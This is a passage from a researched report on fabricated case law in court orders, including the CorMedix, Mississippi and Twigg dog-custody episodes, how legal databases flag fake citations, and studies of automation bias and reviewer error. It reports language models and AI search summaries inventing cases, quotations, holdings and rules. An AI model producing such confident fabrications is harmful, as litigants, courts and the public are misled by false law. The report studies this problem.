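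Grassley wrongly criticised Neals's new *CorMedix* opinion for not mentioning the withdrawn one. Neals quoted a footnote in it that does. The correspondence also contains ordinary slips. A footnote in Grassley's letter lists Wingate as the judge in *CorMedix*, and Wingate's reply twice gives the wrong year in his own case number. Experienced offices make such mistakes without AI, so an error in an order does not by itself show that somebody used it.

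Robert Conrad, the director of the Administrative Office, answered for the judiciary as a whole. In his letter (Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, 2025), he wrote that he had set up an AI task force earlier that year and that it had sent interim guidance to all federal courts on 31 July. This was eight days after the two withdrawals, but the work had probably started before them. The guidance recommends that court staff independently verify everything AI produces and warns them against delegating decisions to AI. It also suggests that they consider whether to disclose their use of AI, and to whom.

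The guidance consists of recommendations and leaves a lot to each judge's discretion. The judiciary declined to share the document, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts*. Grassley wanted something firmer and asked the judiciary in a speech to adopt formal measures, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*.

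Conrad added that his office does not systematically track, nationally, cases in which judges have acted over suspected AI use in court filings. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* takes this to mean that the office keeps no statistics on withdrawn opinions either. His statement was about what parties file, but he gave no figure for judges' own errors. Outside the United States, India's income tax tribunal in Bengaluru also withdrew its own order, in *Buckeye Trust*, which had cited judgments that do not exist.

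### How many chambers use AI?

The best figures on judges' use of AI come from a survey of federal judges in late 2025. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues emailed a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 judges in the groups they were studying, and 112 replied. More than 60% of those who replied had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily (Northwestern Engineering, *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools*, 2026). Legal research was the most common use, and about a third of the judges let their staff use AI (Bloomberg Government, *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds*, 2026).

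A random sample is an improvement on earlier evidence. The National Center for State Courts found that every judge it surveyed was using AI, but the center had picked judges known as early adopters, according to Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*. The weakness of the newer survey is that 390 judges did not reply. If exactly 60% of the 112 respondents had used AI, that would be about 67 judges. The true share for the whole sample would then be 13% if none of the other 390 had used it, and 91% if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely, but judges interested in AI may well have been more willing to reply.

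Judges also know only what their staff tell them, so a survey of judges probably understates how much clerks and interns use AI. Neals's intern had kept quiet about using ChatGPT. If a researcher had asked Neals in June 2025 about AI in his chambers, he would probably have mentioned only his ban.

Many judges have not given their staff clear instructions. AI Productivity, a website about AI tools, reports from the same survey that 25.9% of judges formally permit AI in chambers, about 20% formally prohibit it and nearly a quarter have no policy. Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in California, uses AI for some first drafts of orders. Goddard's *Chambers Guidelines for Use of Generative AI* (2025) let staff use only the tools she has approved and require them to tell her whenever they have used one. She told Bloomberg Government that some student externs learned to write with AI in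 law school and may assume that judges allow it. The disclosure rule helps her identify drafts that need extra care, but like Neals's ban, it depends on staff being honest.

### When the parties have to check the judge

Lawyers who find a fake case in an opponent's brief can complain to a neutral judge and may recover some of their fees. When the fabrication is in a judge's order, they usually have to complain to the judge who issued it. That judge will often decide the rest of the case, so lawyers have good reason to be tactful. Lichtman's letter in *CorMedix* did not mention AI, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*. Mississippi's lawyers first called their request a motion to clarify, although the order named the wrong plaintiffs.

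Lawyers can prove that a citation is false, but they usually can't prove how it got into the order. News From The States reports that Ben Cooper, a law professor at the University of Mississippi, told Mississippi Today that it may be virtually impossible to know whether a judge's staff used AI. In *Payne*, the Georgia Supreme Court could order a prosecutor to hand over her draft and her emails, but the parties can't order a judge's chambers to do the same. Christina Frohock, a law professor interviewed in Law360's *Fed. Judges Unlikely To Face Discipline For Possible AI Use*, said that nobody can compel the judge to explain and that discipline is unlikely. Another professor, Bruce Green, pointed out that ethics rules require judges to work competently and diligently, so discipline is possible.

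The lawyers who complained also gained little at first. Neals reached the same result in his new opinion, and Wingate's corrected order still blocked the law. The winning side has even less reason to speak up, because it might lose the ruling if the order is corrected. In Mississippi, the plaintiffs' lawyers must have known who their clients were, so could easily have recognised the false names in the order. But the state complained within two days, so we can't know whether the plaintiffs' lawyers would have raised the problem themselves.

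The parties are probably better at catching false statements about themselves than invented law. CorMedix knew what it had told investors, and Mississippi's lawyers knew whom they were defending and what the law contained. Lichtman's team also found misquoted decisions, perhaps because securities lawyers know the main cases in their field. But the Mississippi motion's summary of errors omitted *Cousins*, and a newspaper was the first to question that case publicly.

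The Volokh Conspiracy advises litigants to check any adverse decision for hallucinations, because checking is cheaper than an appeal. This is good advice for a party with a lawyer, since confirming that the cited cases exist takes little time. Self-represented litigants would find it harder to follow, because they would have to tell a federal judge that a case in the judge's own order seems to be invented.

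## What happens to a fabrication once it is in the record?

An invented case looks more trustworthy in a signed order than in a lawyer's brief, because readers assume that somebody at the court checked it. In *Torres Campos v. Munoz*, a California dispute over a dog, a lawyer gave that assumption as her excuse for citing an invented case to an appeal court. The appeal judges recognised the fabrication but left the order that contained it in force.

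### From a Reddit article to a signed order

Joan Pablo Torres Campos and Leslie Munoz ended their domestic partnership in 2022. Two years later, Torres Campos asked a San Diego family court for shared custody of their dog, Kyra. Munoz's cousin, the lawyer Roxanne Chung Bonar, represented her for free. The appeal court set out the full history in its March 2026 opinion, which appears in the State Bar of California's course materials, *Is the Use of AI a Choice?*

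Bonar first wrote to Torres's lawyer that two precedents supported her cousin. One was *Marriage of Twigg*, supposedly a 1984 decision that made the parties' emotional well-being crucial in custody disputes. No such case exists, and the reference number cited for it belongs to a criminal case, *People v. Mozingo*. The other, *Marriage of Teegarden*, shares its name with a real decision about financial support for a disabled husband. Bonar gave the wrong year and reference number for that decision and attributed to it a holding it does not contain.

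*Twigg* came from an article on Reddit that a paralegal friend sent to Munoz. Its author, a blogger and animal rescuer who goes by Sassafras Patterdale, called *Twigg* a "watershed" case. Nobody established whether an AI tool had invented the case. Munoz cited it in a sworn declaration, and Torres's lawyer answered without pointing out that *Twigg* did not exist.

After a hearing in September 2024, the commissioner acting as judge made no visitation order and told Torres's lawyer to write up the ruling. This meant the losing side drafted the order, unlike in *Shahid*, *Payne* and *Grant*, where the winners did. The draft cited *Twigg* and *Teegarden*, and the commissioner approved it as matching the oral ruling. A judge would normally expect a lawyer to look for faults in a precedent that defeats her own client, so the citations may have looked especially safe coming from Torres's side.

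Torres appealed but failed to file an opening brief, and the appeal court dismissed his case in August 2025. When he asked the court to reinstate it, Bonar cited both cases again to argue that he was raising nothing new. The court refused his request. Torres's side did not point out that the cases were invented until it made a second request. Bonar called the accusation "entirely unfounded" and supplied two more reference numbers and an exact date for *Twigg*, all of them false. After the court told her to produce a copy, she admitted that the case did not exist.

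Bonar explained that she had assumed *Twigg* had "already been vetted" because it was in the family court's official record. In *Citation Laundering*, Mixon (2026) uses the title phrase for the way a fake case gains credibility each time it passes through an official document. Mixon is a managing attorney at the California Court of Appeal but was writing in a personal capacity. His idea describes the danger well, but Bonar is an odd victim of it, because she had cited *Twigg* in her own letter before any court had seen it and knew that it came from the article. The court fined her $5,000, partly because she never properly explained where the extra details came from. She conceded that she might have got them from AI tools.

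### Why the appeal court let the order stand

The appeal judges agreed with Torres that the order was wrong. California family courts have discretion over pets, so an appeal court intervenes only if a judge has abused that discretion. The appeal judges readily concluded that relying "in material part" on fictional cases is an abuse, but they held that Torres had lost the right to complain about it.

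Under the rule of forfeiture, a party generally cannot raise an error on appeal if it could have asked the trial court to fix the error and did not. Torres's lawyer could have objected when Munoz cited *Twigg*, and could have looked up both cases before putting them in the draft. The judges had discretion to overlook the forfeiture, but declined because that would have excused the lawyer's failure to verify what she submitted.

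The best case for the result is that the fake cases were easiest to remove before the commissioner signed, and Torres's lawyer was writing the text. The judges were confident that an objection then would have prevented the error. A different rule would also invite abuse, because a lawyer who had just lost could slip an invented case into the draft order, say nothing and use it later to get the order cancelled. Torres's lawyer seems merely to have been careless, but courts usually hold clients to their lawyers' mistakes, and an exception for careless drafting would weaken lawyers' incentive to check.

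The main argument against the result is that invented law harms people outside the case. The judges themselves wrote that reliance on fake cases "erodes public confidence in our judicial system", and it is hard to see why one party's silence should settle a problem that affects the public. The commissioner was also responsible for checking the order, and forfeiture does nothing to enforce that responsibility. The consequences were also uneven, since Munoz kept her win although her side had introduced *Twigg*, while Torres lost his best argument because of his lawyer's mistake.

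It is also unclear how free Torres's lawyer was to leave the two cases out. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Appeals Court Upholds Trial Court Order That Cited Hallucinated Cases* notes that the draft was apparently supposed to reflect what had happened at the hearing. If the commissioner had mentioned *Twigg* aloud, an accurate draft would have had to include it, though the lawyer could still have warned the court that it was fake. The appeal record included no transcript, so the judges could not tell what the commissioner had said.

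The court could have avoided much of this conflict by sending the order back for new reasoning that left out the two cases, as Georgia's Supreme Court did in *Payne*, where the defence lawyers had also failed to notice the fabrications. Torres would not have needed a new hearing, and might well have lost again. Forfeiture is a reasonable way to decide who should bear the consequences of the mistake, but it is plainly worse than correcting the order as a way to keep invented law out of court orders.

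The judges relied both on what Torres's lawyer had drafted and on her failure to object, and they called the circumstances "highly unusual". A losing party who writes a fake case into the order has a weak complaint, but the complaint is stronger if the party merely failed to notice a fake case in the other side's brief. Lawyers often miss fake cases, so if later courts read the decision to mean that silence alone is forfeiture, many orders that rest on invented cases will be safe from appeal.

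### Did the fabrication change the result?

Even a party who objects in time may not get a new decision, because appeal courts generally ignore harmless errors, meaning those that did not affect the outcome. How easily they can apply this test to a fake case depends on what the trial judge was deciding.

The test is easiest to apply to a pure question of law, because the appeal judges decide it afresh and the fake case no longer affects the answer. In *Grant*, the appeal court could decide afresh whether the school district was immune.

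It is harder to tell whether a fabrication affected a discretionary decision. The order about the dog, Kyra, gave two reasons for refusing Torres. The first, based on the fake cases *Twigg* and *Teegarden*, was that further contact would be bad for the parties' mental stability. The second, for which the order cited no case, was that Torres had no substantial relationship with Kyra because he had not visited her in the past year. If the second reason was enough by itself, the fake cases were harmless. But if the commissioner thought *Twigg* required a court to put the parties' stability first, the fake cases could have determined the outcome. The appeal judges wrote that the cases may have influenced how much weight the commissioner gave to stability, but they did not resolve the question because forfeiture had already settled the appeal.

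A transcript would have helped, and the lack of one also defeated Torres's other argument, that California should adopt a multi-factor test for pet custody. A missing transcript mattered less in *Shahid*, which the California judges cited with approval. There, the fake cases rebutted the presumption that the trial court was right. The obvious difference is that Shahid's opponent had written the order against her, so Shahid had done nothing to forfeit her complaint.

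Sending the question back to the trial judge is not a perfect test either, because a judge who has already chosen a result may find real cases to support it. Neals reached the same result in his second *CorMedix* opinion, which could mean that the false quotations had never mattered or that he was reluctant to change his mind.

### How legal databases treat fake cases

Most lawyers read opinions on Westlaw or Lexis. When a court issues an opinion, both services copy its text and link its citations to the decisions they refer to. Their citators also use the citations to record how later courts have treated each decision. Fake citations cause trouble because they follow the same pattern of volume, series and page as real ones.

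The fake *Varghese* opinion that Castel attached to his *Mata* decision had a watermark telling readers not to cite or quote it as legal authority. According to UNC Law Library, both services still took in the full text and added live links to its citations, including those to other fake cases. Within a few days they had replaced the text with an image of the opinion and added disclaimers, so readers can still examine it but have no links to follow.

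Both services now put a notice at the top of an opinion that discusses fabrications. They keep the false citation, because it is part of what the court wrote, but remove its link. However, they have sometimes linked a fake case to the real decision with the same reference number. With *Twigg*, that mistake would send a reader to *Mozingo*, the criminal case, and might lead a citator to count *Mozingo* as a precedent on pets.

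The wording of the notices has changed. A Westlaw copy of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Hatch v. College Ave Student Loans* (2026), from March, has a notice about citations that "are incorrect or do not actually exist". By June the notice described the citations as unverified, probably from AI tools that a party or lawyer had used, and "not attributable to the Court". The June wording suits an opinion like *Mata*, in which the judge describes a lawyer's fake cases, but it would be false for one like the first opinion in *CorMedix*, where the errors were the court's own.

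Lexis was introducing a pink warning triangle in June and planned to let readers jump to the first suspect citation and see what was wrong with it. The possible labels are a fictional citation, a fictional name attached to a real citation, a fictional quotation and a fictional holding. The labels for quotations and holdings would be the most useful, because a reader who clicks through to a real case may otherwise assume that the quotation or holding is also real.

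By 5 June 2026, Lexis had flagged 889 opinions (673 from federal courts) and Westlaw had flagged 797 (645 from federal courts). In most of these opinions, a judge had already found the fabrication and was deciding what to do about it. An order whose author never suspected its citations has a greater need for a notice but is much less likely to get one.

### Do fabricated cases spread?

*Varghese* has hardly spread. UNC Law Library found in June that only one other court had cited it, whereas courts had cited *Mata* 289 times by Lexis's count and 265 by Westlaw's. That court was the Fifth Circuit, which used *Varghese* as an example of a fabrication in *Fletcher v. Experian* in February 2026. The judges noted that the brief in *Mata* had named their colleague Patrick Higginbotham as a member of the panel that supposedly decided *Varghese*. But *Varghese* may be the best-known fake case in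 the world, and anyone who searches for it finds warnings that would not exist for an obscure one.

There is little evidence of a court relying on an invented case because an earlier court did, which is the outcome lawyers have most reason to fear. *Twigg* comes closest, since Bonar defended it to a higher court partly because a lower court had adopted it. But both courts were dealing with the same dispute, and the higher court did not accept it.

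Repeated fabrication within one dispute is easier to find. The Chicago Housing Authority's law firm admitted that a post-trial motion it filed cited a fake case from ChatGPT. Above the Law's *Biglaw AI Apocalypse Brews As One Fake Case Turns Into Litany* (2025) reports that the plaintiffs then reviewed the docket and found false citations in several filings.

Science offers clearer examples of later papers citing a fabrication, some of them older than chatbots. Retraction Watch's *The "phantom reference"* (2017) describes how Pieter Kroonenberg, a Dutch statistician, looked for a paper called "The art of writing a scientific article" and discovered that neither the paper nor its journal existed. Other authors had cited it almost 400 times, according to the Web of Science database. Tay's *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* discusses another non-existent paper, which has 43 citations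 in Google Scholar.

AI seems to be adding fabricated references to the scientific record. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in scientific papers and found a growing number that match no real publication but already have entries in Google Scholar, because other papers cite them. Someone who looks up such a work may take the entry as proof that it exists. The study's method has a similar weakness. It accepts a reference as genuine if Google Scholar consistently shows several papers citing the same title, so a fake that enough authors had copied would pass.

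Fake cases are probably less likely to get into the legal databases. Westlaw and Lexis normally create a page for a decision after a court issues it, and a citation alone does not create one. A lawyer who looks there for the fake opinion itself will therefore find nothing, however many briefs mention it. But this helps only people who use such a database. Munoz found *Twigg* on a public website, and Bonar had no paid research subscription.

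AI search tools could help false law spread further by presenting one web page's mistake to everyone who asks. In the closest documented example, Above the Law's *Google's AI Summary Invents State Ethics Rules* (2026) reports that Google's AI summaries said Pennsylvania requires lawyers to disclose AI use in all court filings. No such statewide rule exists, though some of the state's judges have their own orders on AI. Brian Alenduff, who maintains a tracker of these rules, believes the claim began in a blog post by a company selling legal AI. A second website repeated the post's wording, so even a careful reader could have found what looked like confirmation. Nobody seems to have documented an AI search tool spreading an invented case this way, though the mechanism would be the same.

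In *Luck v Secretary, Services Australia* (2025), the Federal Court of Australia removed the name and citation of a nonexistent case from its published reasons so that AI systems would not spread them. Gaye Luck had cited the case when she asked two judges to step aside from her appeal, as an example of one of them refusing to do so. The court suspected that a language model had invented it.

Castel had instead named the fake cases and printed one in full. Removing a fake case's name from a decision keeps the name out of search tools, but a lawyer who meets the same fake elsewhere then cannot find the decision that exposed it. For a case like *Twigg*, which was already on the public web, a published warning is probably more useful. If a fake has appeared in only one filing, leaving out its name does very little harm.

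### Correcting the record

A party can withdraw or correct its own filing, but errors can remain if the correction is not checked carefully. Wingate's corrected order still cited a case that does not exist. In a reply brief in the California case *Kjoller v. Superior Court*, Civil Rights Corps (2026), a legal advocacy group, accuses prosecutors of being slow to withdraw briefs with fabricated citations and of claiming to have fixed errors that they had not. The prosecutors later audited their past briefs and found more citation errors, which they say did not come from AI. The brief complains that they did not explain how they did the audit. These are one side's allegations, but Lacey's lawyers made a similar mistake when they corrected only the two citations that the special master had questioned.

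When a judge withdraws an opinion, the false text leaves the docket, but readers may not learn why. Neals withdrew his *CorMedix* opinion with a short order that gave no reasons. Charlotin's database and Grassley both describe the replacement opinion as saying nothing about what had happened, despite its footnote. A short public explanation on the docket would have prevented this confusion and warned anyone who had saved the first version during the three weeks it was available.

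Vacating an order is the strongest remedy but also the slowest, and deadlines limit who can ask for it. The main routes in the federal courts are below.

| Route | Deadline | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the judge to revise an order before the case ends | Any time before final judgment | The judge may refuse |
| Appeal a final judgment | Usually 30 days, or 60 if the federal government is a party | Forfeiture and harmless error |
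| Ask the judge to reopen the judgment for a mistake | A reasonable time, at most one year | The judge has discretion |
| Ask the judge to reopen it for an opponent's misconduct | A reasonable time, at most one year | The party must prove the misconduct |
| Claim fraud on the court | None | Usually requires deliberate deception |

In *Kemp v. United States* (2022), the US Supreme Court held that a judge's error of law counts as a mistake under the reopening rule, so the one-year limit applies. A party who discovers after 13 months that a judgment rests on an invented case has therefore probably missed the deadline for the most obvious ground for reopening it. Fraud on the court has no deadline, but it requires deliberate deception, so it doesn't cover a lawyer who sincerely believed a chatbot. The remaining exceptions are narrow, and courts rarely apply them to ordinary legal errors.

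These deadlines exist because people need to know when a case is over so that they can sell a house, pay a debt or plan around a custody arrangement. An exception for every false citation would also cover many harmless ones. But a losing party who has no reason to suspect a fabrication may not look for one until the deadline has passed.

### When nobody appeals

If nobody challenges an order in time, it remains binding on the parties even if every case it cites is invented. The winner can enforce it, and the loser can face penalties for disobeying it. Other judges do not have to follow a trial court's decision, so most of the harm falls on the people in the case. An invented case in a published appeal decision would be worse, because lower courts would have to follow the resulting rule.

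The winner's lawyer might later discover an invented case in the brief, but the duty to report it expires. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, on which most states base their own, the duty of candour ends with the proceeding, when an appeal court has affirmed the judgment or the time to appeal has run out. After that, the rule does not clearly require the lawyer to tell the court, and the client has good reason to prefer silence.

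*Twigg* nearly escaped notice this way. By the time Torres's side identified it as invented, the appeal court had dismissed his appeal over the missing brief and had once refused to reinstate it. If he had given up then, *Twigg* would have stayed in the family court's order as an apparently genuine precedent. The appeal court affirmed that order, so *Twigg* is still in it, but a published opinion now states that the case does not exist.

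## Why do overloaded reviewers miss errors they were told to look for?

Several professionals handled *Twigg* before anyone identified it as invented, and all of them had a duty to check the law they relied on. Judges usually blame such failures on carelessness. Decades of psychology experiments on why conscientious people overlook errors point to more specific causes. Most of the subjects were doctors or volunteers searching pictures, so applying the results to law clerks and citations takes some judgment.

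### Accepting the machine's answer

Automation bias, which may have misled Copeland in *Lacey*, first drew researchers' attention in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the clearest measurement of it, a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and put each one into a standard category for how suspicious it looked. They were shown a suggested category for each mammogram and believed it came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

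| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestions were correct. Experience mattered only when the suggestions were wrong, and even then the most experienced radiologists gave the right answer less than half the time. The review warns against treating these figures as rates for everyday practice. Nobody was using a real product, and users might soon stop trusting an AI system that was wrong 30% of the time.

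A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine readers each look at 20 brain scans twice, once with AI markings and once without. On scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. The very experienced readers gave that rating 19 times out of 30 in both conditions. The numbers are small, but experience helped here as it did in the mammogram experiment. This is a concern for courts because recent law graduates check most citations in chambers.

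Telling people to be careful may not be enough. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research in which clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong AI advice even after being told the system was unreliable. Sullivan & Cromwell's lawyers were told in training to trust nothing, and the firm still filed fabrications. A second opinion from AI can also make people more confident without making them look again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists sometimes kept their rating of a mammogram and changed only how sure they were of it. The main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment. The lawyer in *Noland*, who had three AI systems check a brief written with a fourth, may have been reassured in the same way.

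These results apply most directly to people who know they are using AI, such as a lawyer drafting a brief or a clerk summarising a docket with a chatbot. Later reviewers, such as opposing lawyers and judges, often don't know that AI was involved. If they accept a fake citation, it is usually because they trust the lawyer who signed the brief, and the mammogram experiment did not test that kind of trust.

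The effect of automation bias also depends on the kind of error. Rating a mammogram takes judgment, so a confident suggestion can sway a doubtful reader. Whether a case exists is mostly a matter of fact, which a reviewer can check without relying on the AI. With fabricated cases, automation bias therefore probably leads to missed errors by persuading people not to search. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. If lawyers do the same, they should be most likely to accept misstated holdings, which take the longest to check. Checking a holding is also more like rating a mammogram, because the reviewer has to weigh a confident claim against a long and sometimes ambiguous opinion.

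### Looking for something rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 with volunteers who searched images for a target. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, a 2025 paper.

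People who rarely find a target seem to give up each search sooner, and they want stronger evidence before they report one. Some misses are hasty key presses, which volunteers can catch if the experimenter lets them correct their last answer.

The drop can be much steeper for extremely rare targets. In a game that imitates airport baggage screening, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

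Professionals are susceptible too. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites studies that found the effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners. In a Swedish study, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read a set of scans with far more cancers than usual. They caught a much larger share of the cancers than the original screening had, and raised more false alarms. The rarity of cancer in ordinary screening may explain much of the difference, although the radiologists also knew that no patient's treatment depended on their answers.

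Fake citations are probably rare enough to cause the same problem. Suppose, as in the earlier example about opposing counsel, that one brief in 100 contains fabrications and two of its 25 citations are fake. A clerk who checked all 100 briefs would find two fakes among 2,500 citations, or 0.08%. The players usually missed items that appeared this rarely.

The comparison is imperfect, because a database search that finds nothing is much harder to overlook than a faint shape in an X-ray. The effect more likely operates before and after the search. A clerk who has looked up hundreds of genuine citations has learned that the next one will almost certainly be genuine too, and may stop looking them up. If a search does come back empty, the clerk may blame the database. That is often correct, but Schwartz made the same assumption in *Mata* and was wrong.

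The prevalence effect should be weaker for misstated holdings than for invented cases, even though misstated holdings are harder to recognise. Lawyers have always stretched precedents, so clerks encounter such errors fairly often and have reason to expect them.

### Checking for hours

Attention also declines during a long task. In Norman Mackworth's classic experiment, published in 1948, people spent two hours watching a pointer move around a clock face in regular steps and reporting its occasional double steps. Their performance dropped noticeably after the first half hour.

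Cite-checking is less monotonous than watching a clock. The reviewer sets the pace, can take breaks and reads something different each time, so half an hour is probably too low a limit. But the task can last far longer than Mackworth's. The longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected has 1,000 citations, which would take 100 hours to check at six minutes each.

Fatigue is still the weakest of these explanations for the failures in court. None of the judges' and lawyers' accounts describes somebody who opened case after case and then missed a fake near the end. LoDuca in *Mata* and the lawyers in *Lacey* never looked up the fake cases. Tiredness from other work may have made them less inclined to start checking, but that is different from losing concentration while checking. A researcher could test for lost concentration by planting errors evenly through long briefs and comparing what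 share of them reviewers catch in the first and last quarters.

### Text that reads well

Readers tend to be suspicious of bad writing, which language models seldom produce. In 2025 Biro and colleagues tested whether doctors would catch mistakes in AI-drafted replies to patients. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors each received 18 patient messages with draft replies, four of which contained errors. The doctors could edit the drafts before "sending" them. For each error, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to correct it adequately, according to the medical reference service epocrates.

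Rarity and fatigue cannot easily explain this result, because more than a fifth of the drafts contained an error and the doctors had only 18 messages to read. They may have missed errors because of automation bias or the quality of the writing, or some may have seen a problem but thought it too minor to fix. Biro's study cannot separate these three explanations, because it had no comparison group reading clumsy drafts or drafts by human colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent text makes automation bias worse, but found no study that had tested this directly.

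There is better evidence that good writing is a poor guide to accuracy. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes an experiment by Kaur and colleagues with 20 replies to patients, half by doctors and half by a version of GPT. Healthcare professionals rated the AI's replies as more readable and more empathetic, but not significantly more accurate. They recognised 73% of the AI's replies but mistook half of the doctors' replies for the AI's. A reader who judges accuracy by style will therefore suspect much honest work and trust some work that is wrong.

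In January 2024, the Bar Council, the professional body for English barristers, published guidance warning that language models can produce "convincing but false content". The High Court quoted the guidance in *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey*, a 2025 decision on fake citations.

Of these experiments, Biro's is the closest to a judge's review of a proposed order. In both, a busy professional receives a finished draft, can change anything in it and takes responsibility for the result. The doctors may have had the easier task, because a medical error can conflict with what a doctor already knows, whereas an invented case may state the law correctly. A garbled citation might once have suggested carelessness, but a language model formats citations correctly whether or not the case exists.

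### Studies that found little harm, or a benefit

Professionals do not always trust AI too much. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises a randomised trial from 2024 in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, against 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who had the model seem to have ignored or overlooked much of its correct advice, which is the opposite of automation bias. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions a later trial in which doctors with GPT-4 did modestly better on patient care tasks.

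*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, looked for signs that doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments. Researchers trained software to distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't, and it did little better than guessing. This suggests that the doctors weren't copying wholesale, but it doesn't show whether they would have caught a serious mistake. The three trials measured how useful ordinary AI advice was, whereas Dratsch and Biro measured what people did with errors. A tool can improve average results even if its users are poor at noticing when it fails.

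Human review can also work very well. *For the record*, a review of software that writes up medical consultations, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Errors were common in those notes, so reviewers had good reason to expect them, and a misheard word often makes a sentence nonsensical. Reviewers have less reason to expect fabricated citations, which also don't make the text nonsensical. The review also reports that omissions are especially hard to spot. The equivalent in a brief would be a binding precedent that the drafter left out, which a cite-check can't reveal.

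In the Swedish screening study, radiologists with AI support detected 7% fewer cancers, but they also raised fewer false alarms and needed 13 seconds per examination instead of 21. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In court, a false alarm wastes a few minutes on further searching, while a missed fabrication can waste months, so courts should be less willing than a screening programme to accept more misses in return for speed.

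### How much time do chambers have?

None of these experiments gave people the workload of a federal court. In the year to 30 June 2026, the federal trial courts received 678 new filings for each judgeship, up from 571 the year before, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile*. Of these, 530 were civil cases, and most of the rest were criminal. Each judgeship had 847 cases pending. Weighted filings, which count demanding cases more heavily, rose by less, from 511 to 584 for each judgeship.

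Immigration cases account for part of the increase. In March 2026 the courts received about 86 times as many petitions from detained noncitizens challenging their detention as a year earlier, judging by the growth rate in TRAC's *Civil Filings for March 2026*. Judges must handle many of these petitions quickly, which leaves less time for ordinary motions.

The load in 2026 is heavy, but the national average was higher in the year to June 2021, at 694 filings per judgeship. The load also varies widely between courts. In the latest year, the federal court in western New York received 1,017 filings per judgeship, and the one in Maine received 293.

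Vacancies explain less of the pressure on federal courts than they used to. On 1 August 2026, 25 of the 870 life-tenured federal judgeships were vacant (Ballotpedia, 2026). In February, the Federal Bar Association (2026) had counted 37 vacancies in a slightly larger group of 890 positions, and the courts classed 15 of those vacancies as emergencies. The August figure will have changed by now, since McNeil (2026), in *All of Trump’s pending judicial nominees are men*, counted 21 nominees still awaiting confirmation in mid-November. Over the year to June, trial judgeships were vacant for a combined 262 months, about 3% of the total months available, compared with 11% four years earlier. The number of trial judgeships stayed at 677 throughout. The 590 magistrate judges listed in Ballotpedia's *United States federal courts* take on some of the work.

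Checking a single brief can take up much of the time available for a motion. If a brief has 30 citations and a clerk spends six minutes on each, the check takes three hours, and the opponent's brief takes another three if it is equally long. Six minutes is enough to find the case and compare a quotation, but it is only half the time that the earlier examples allowed for a full cite-check.

The caseload profile does not give the time chambers spend on each motion, so a comparison needs assumptions. If a judge's two clerks together work 4,000 hours a year and spend half of them on civil motions, they have 2,000 hours for those motions. If a quarter of the judge's 530 new civil cases each lead to one disputed motion, the clerks have about 15 hours per motion. If half of the cases do, they have about seven and a half. In that time they have to read the briefs, research the law and draft the decision.

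| Check | Time per citation | One brief (30 citations) | Both briefs (60 citations) | Share of the clerks' time for the motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | 1 minute | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 7% to 13% |
| Does it exist, and is the quotation right? | 6 minutes | 3 hours | 6 hours | 40% to 80% |
| Full cite-check | 12 minutes | 6 hours | 12 hours | 80% to 160% |

On these assumptions, chambers have time to confirm that every case exists, but not to fully check every citation routinely. The actual extra time is somewhat lower, because a clerk who researches a motion properly will open the most important cases anyway. It is higher when the parties file long reply briefs, and much higher for a state judge without a clerk. Lack of time is therefore a good explanation for missing a misquotation or misstated holding, but only a partial explanation for missing an invented case in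 federal court.

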